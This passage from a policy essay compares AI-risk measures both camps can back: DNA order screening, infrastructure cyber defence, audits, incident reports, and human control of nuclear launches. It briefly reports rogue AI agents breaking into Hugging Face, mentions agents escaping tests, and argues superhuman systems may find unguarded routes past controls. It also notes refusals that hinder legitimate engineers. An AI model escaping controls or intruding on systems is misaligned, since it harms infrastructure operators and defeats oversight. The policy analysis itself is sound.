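It does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, a Senate bill from Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would direct the Commerce Department to regulate the suppliers, whoever their customers are. A week after the White House acted, NTI was still urging Congress to merge the Senate bill with a House bill and pass the result.

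No American law can make every DNA provider screen its orders, since about 34% of the world's providers are in China. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026), who work at Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on this problem, want more than 80% of providers to screen by 2030. Even if every provider outside China did so, only about 66% would screen, so the target depends on Chinese companies. A high percentage can also give false comfort, because a determined attacker will look for a supplier that doesn't screen.

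Screening has broad support, but the evidence that it works is much weaker. Most current systems check whether an order resembles a known danger, and Gammack, who sells DNA and wants screening rules, admits that this becomes less reliable when AI designs something unfamiliar. Monrad and colleagues, who have championed screening for years, want 90% of providers to recognise dangerous orders in realistic tests by 2030. They also say that the usual checks are not enough on their own, and that screening could one day prove less robust than they had hoped. NIST will run realistic tests like these under the new policy, so the evidence should improve. Screening will still do nothing about natural epidemics or pathogens that laboratories already hold.

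### Defending power stations and hospitals

In May 2017 WannaCry, a computer worm that did not involve AI, disrupted about a third of the NHS trusts that run England's hospitals and other health services. It used a Windows flaw that Microsoft had published a fix for two months earlier. The fix would have protected a hospital equally well against a criminal with an AI agent or an AI agent that had escaped from a test, if either had used the same flaw. The same is true of other ordinary precautions, such as offline backups and accounts that can reach only what their users need.

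Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that protection against misuse should come mainly from defences like these, because a model often lacks the context to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. For example, a thief could ask a chatbot for a persuasive email to a bank's employees, just as a marketing department might, and do the incriminating parts elsewhere. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training can still stop the fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor also think AI tends to help defenders more than attackers, since a company can search its own software for flaws before anyone else does. Google has added language models to its tools for testing open-source programs, and finds more security problems as a result.

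But defenders must fix flaws as well as find them. AI might reveal the same flaw to an attacker and a hospital on the same day. If the attacker needs one day to exploit it and the hospital needs 60 days to install a fix, the hospital is exposed for 59 days, however good its search tools are. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves argue that organisations adopt technology slowly, which suggests that many defenders will be late. That may be why the two want governments to give defenders incentives to use AI.

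Governments had not finished this work by the end of 2026, as the National Cyber Security Centre's two-year deadline for defending British infrastructure shows. The British government's proposed power to inspect AI developers wouldn't replace a waterworks' old control system. The waterworks has to pay for a new one, although much of the benefit goes to everyone who drinks the water, so it will probably spend too little unless a regulator insists or the government helps.

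Good maintenance also can't fix flaws that nobody knows about, and OpenAI's agents found some of those in July. Restricted access and quick detection still help in such cases. Hugging Face, for example, noticed the intruders before OpenAI did. Even perfect cyber defence would not prevent harm from a system using access that people willingly gave it, such as one that makes biased decisions or runs a power grid badly.

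### Audits and incident reports

An outside auditor can check hiring software for bias or an AI agent for attempts to escape its controls. A regulator can learn about both bad medical advice from a chatbot and a break-in by rogue AI agents from mandatory incident reports. Audits therefore appeal to people on both sides of the debate over present and future harms.

Audits for bias and audits for loss of control overlap less than their shared name suggests. An auditor testing for bias compares how the software treats similar applicants from different groups, while one testing for loss of control reads records of what AI agents did and tries to provoke them into misbehaving. Someone trained for one may be unable to do the other. The overlap is mostly in legal arrangements, such as a right of access, protection for whistleblowers, and an authority that collects reports and can act on them.

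In the joint Asterisk statement, both camps ask for audits while a company is training a model as well as at the end. An audit held only before release would have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. Both camps also ask for legal protection for outside safety researchers.

There is good evidence that outsiders find things insiders miss or don't disclose. Epic's sepsis tool did well in the company's own tests but badly in hospitals. Outside investigators worked out how many agents had joined the July attack, though only after the damage was done. Neither case shows that regular audits prevent accidents. Data on AI incidents are also poor. Narayanan and Kapoor note in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, takes its cases from news reports, so it misses incidents journalists don't hear about. Compulsory reporting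 would capture some of these.

The laws in California and New York require incident reports but not outside audits, and the White House accord calls for an auditor or evaluator without naming a common method. Stix and Maas had already warned in 2021 that people may think they agree on a policy when they agree only on a principle, such as that developers should be responsible. Agreement on a certification scheme with named tests is agreement on a policy, because a company can fail the tests.

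An auditor can also miss the problem, and even a correct finding changes nothing unless the company or a regulator acts on it.

### Who decides to launch

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from clouds had apparently triggered the satellite warning.

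Requiring a human to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons gives people a chance to catch a mistake caused by a faulty sensor, hacked software or a misaligned AI system. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged a missile warning to be false in 1983, but his case is weaker evidence for this than its fame suggests. He couldn't have launched anything himself, and nobody knows whether his superiors would have believed the alarm. The requirement also doesn't protect against people who start a nuclear war on purpose.

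The rule has very little downside, so even someone who thinks an AI takeover is impossible has no reason to oppose it. Both camps in the Asterisk statement accept it for current AI systems, but according to a footnote, the *AI 2027* camp thinks it might make sense to hand important decisions to AI in the future, once someone has rigorously shown that those systems are aligned or adequately controlled.

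The United States, the United Kingdom and France committed to human control over the use of nuclear weapons in 2022, and China did so in a 2024 statement by Biden and Xi. The two pledges cover four of the nine nuclear-armed states, and neither provides for inspections. The new AI dialogue between the United States and China would be an obvious place to seek stronger commitments.

The pledges also barely cover advice from AI systems. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, which might leave a president ten minutes to decide. If an AI system summarises the radar data and recommends a response, the president still makes the decision but has almost nothing else to base it on. A better rule would also cover warning and planning software, but it would be much harder to verify, because an inspector can't see from outside how far an officer relies on a program.

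### The sceptics' programme

Narayanan and Kapoor support most of these measures but draw the opposite conclusion from the overlap. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they write that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than it is an internet risk. They would be glad if fear of AI finally made governments spend enough on pandemic prevention, but they think relabelling old dangers as AI risks would push governments towards the wrong measures. In the invented budget, the laboratory network is worth buying even when p is zero, so a government can buy it without taking a view on AI.

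They call their programme resilience, and the essay sorts its measures into four groups:

- Protection for institutions that AI may weaken, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
- The knowledge that good policy needs, including research on risks, transparency from developers of high-stakes systems, and technical experts in government.
- Practical defences, such as early-warning systems, reports of harmful events, and legal protection for whistleblowers and researchers.
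- Wide access to AI, through competition and open models, with several regulators instead of one.

They call every measure except wide access a "no regret" policy because it would help whatever AI turns out to be. They admit that wide access could make a superintelligence harder to control, and recommend that governments pursue it cautiously and be ready to change course.

They reject nonproliferation, or keeping powerful AI in a few hands, because the knowledge of how to build it has already spread, training becomes cheaper every year, and criminals can ignore licences. They also think it creates a new weakness. If thousands of products depend on the same few models, a flaw in one model exposes every product that uses it. Computer worms could spread so widely in the 2000s for a similar reason, because so many people used Microsoft Windows.

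The programme is convincing where an attacker, human or not, has to get past a point that someone can guard. But Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they say that whatever works against existing bioterrorism will also work against the AI-assisted kind. Monrad and colleagues report that many current screening methods may be inadequate without further fixes because of what AI agents can now do. NTI wants NIST to test screening systems against AI-designed sequences. Working out which fixes are needed requires studying what AI can do, and that is AI policy even if a biosecurity budget funds it.

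AI risk also affects how much of a shared measure to buy. In the invented example, a second laboratory network would catch fewer natural outbreaks than the first. If it saved only $1.5 billion from natural outbreaks and $10 billion × p from AI, it would justify spending $2 billion only if p were above 5%. The sceptic and the worried official would therefore agree on building the first network but disagree about adding the second. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves cite the old complaint that governments underinvest in pandemic prevention. If that complaint is right, governments are still spending less than both camps would support, and for now both have the same reason to ask for more.

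### What the shared measures leave out

Some measures against AI risk have few other benefits. Alignment research is partly an exception, since it has made chatbots less offensive and easier to sell, and companies will pay for that. They don't have the same commercial reason to fund research on controlling systems smarter than people. Securing a model's weights, the numbers a developer obtains by training it, protects a trade secret, but the extra expense of keeping out a hostile intelligence service is worthwhile for the public mainly if a stolen model would be dangerous. Limits on training have the fewest other benefits, since they mostly just delay useful products if there is no danger.

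A government that bought only what sceptics could support would never buy any of these, however large the danger. If p were 50%, the hypothetical safeguards would save $20 billion on average at a cost of $2 billion, but the government would still reject them because they would not be worth buying if p were zero. The argument from human failings has the same weakness.

Whether the shared measures are enough depends on how capable AI becomes. The AI Futures Project rejects the claim that people can manage the risk by controlling AI systems without aligning them. In the joint Asterisk statement, its members accept that other controls help with weaker systems but expect them to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. For example, a check at a DNA company may stop a system about as resourceful as the human attackers it was designed to stop, but a much cleverer system might find an unguarded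 route. In that case, the shared measures would only give researchers more time to work on alignment. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that defences outside the model will hold, much of the money for aligning a superintelligence will be wasted. A politician can support every shared measure without deciding which side is right or whether to fund alignment research.

### When one safeguard weakens another

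Measures against one risk can also interfere with measures against another. If a developer publishes a model's weights, a hospital's security team can use the model to search for flaws and independent researchers can study it, but a criminal can also remove its safeguards and use it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect wide access to favour defenders. They concede in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, however, that the measures that would protect people from a superintelligence can conflict with those that suit a normal technology, and that compromise is unlikely to work. Their advice to stay ready to change course is hard to apply to published weights, because nobody can recall them. A developer could give defenders a new model some months before everyone else, but this helps only if the defenders use the time to install fixes.

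Refusals raise the same difficulty. A model that refuses to look for flaws in software hinders a careless thief, but it also hinders the engineer who maintains a power station's computers, and a well-funded attacker can train his own model. Trying to make refusals more accurate also reduces privacy. A chatbot that could read a user's search history might recognise malicious requests better, but hackers would then have more private data to steal.

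Even transparency, which both camps support, has a drawback in DNA screening. If an auditor published the names of companies that failed a test, honest customers could avoid them, but attackers could also seek them out. Monrad and colleagues therefore want public rules and disclosures to leave attackers uncertain about which suppliers might let a dangerous order through. By contrast, campaigners usually want as much information as possible about AI developers to be public.

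Stix and Maas treat agreements without a shared theory as a stopgap. They warn that such an agreement might break down suddenly, since nobody has worked out where it ends, and that a quick deal on one policy may cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to prefer another. People who fear AI and people who don't can still both support extending DNA screening to private buyers. Once Congress has done that, a legislator who thinks the AI threat is negligible may want to spend the next $2 billion on repairs to hospital computers, while a colleague who takes it seriously may want to spend it on alignment research. Even if they voted the same way on screening, they'll have to argue about AI risk to settle how to spend the money.
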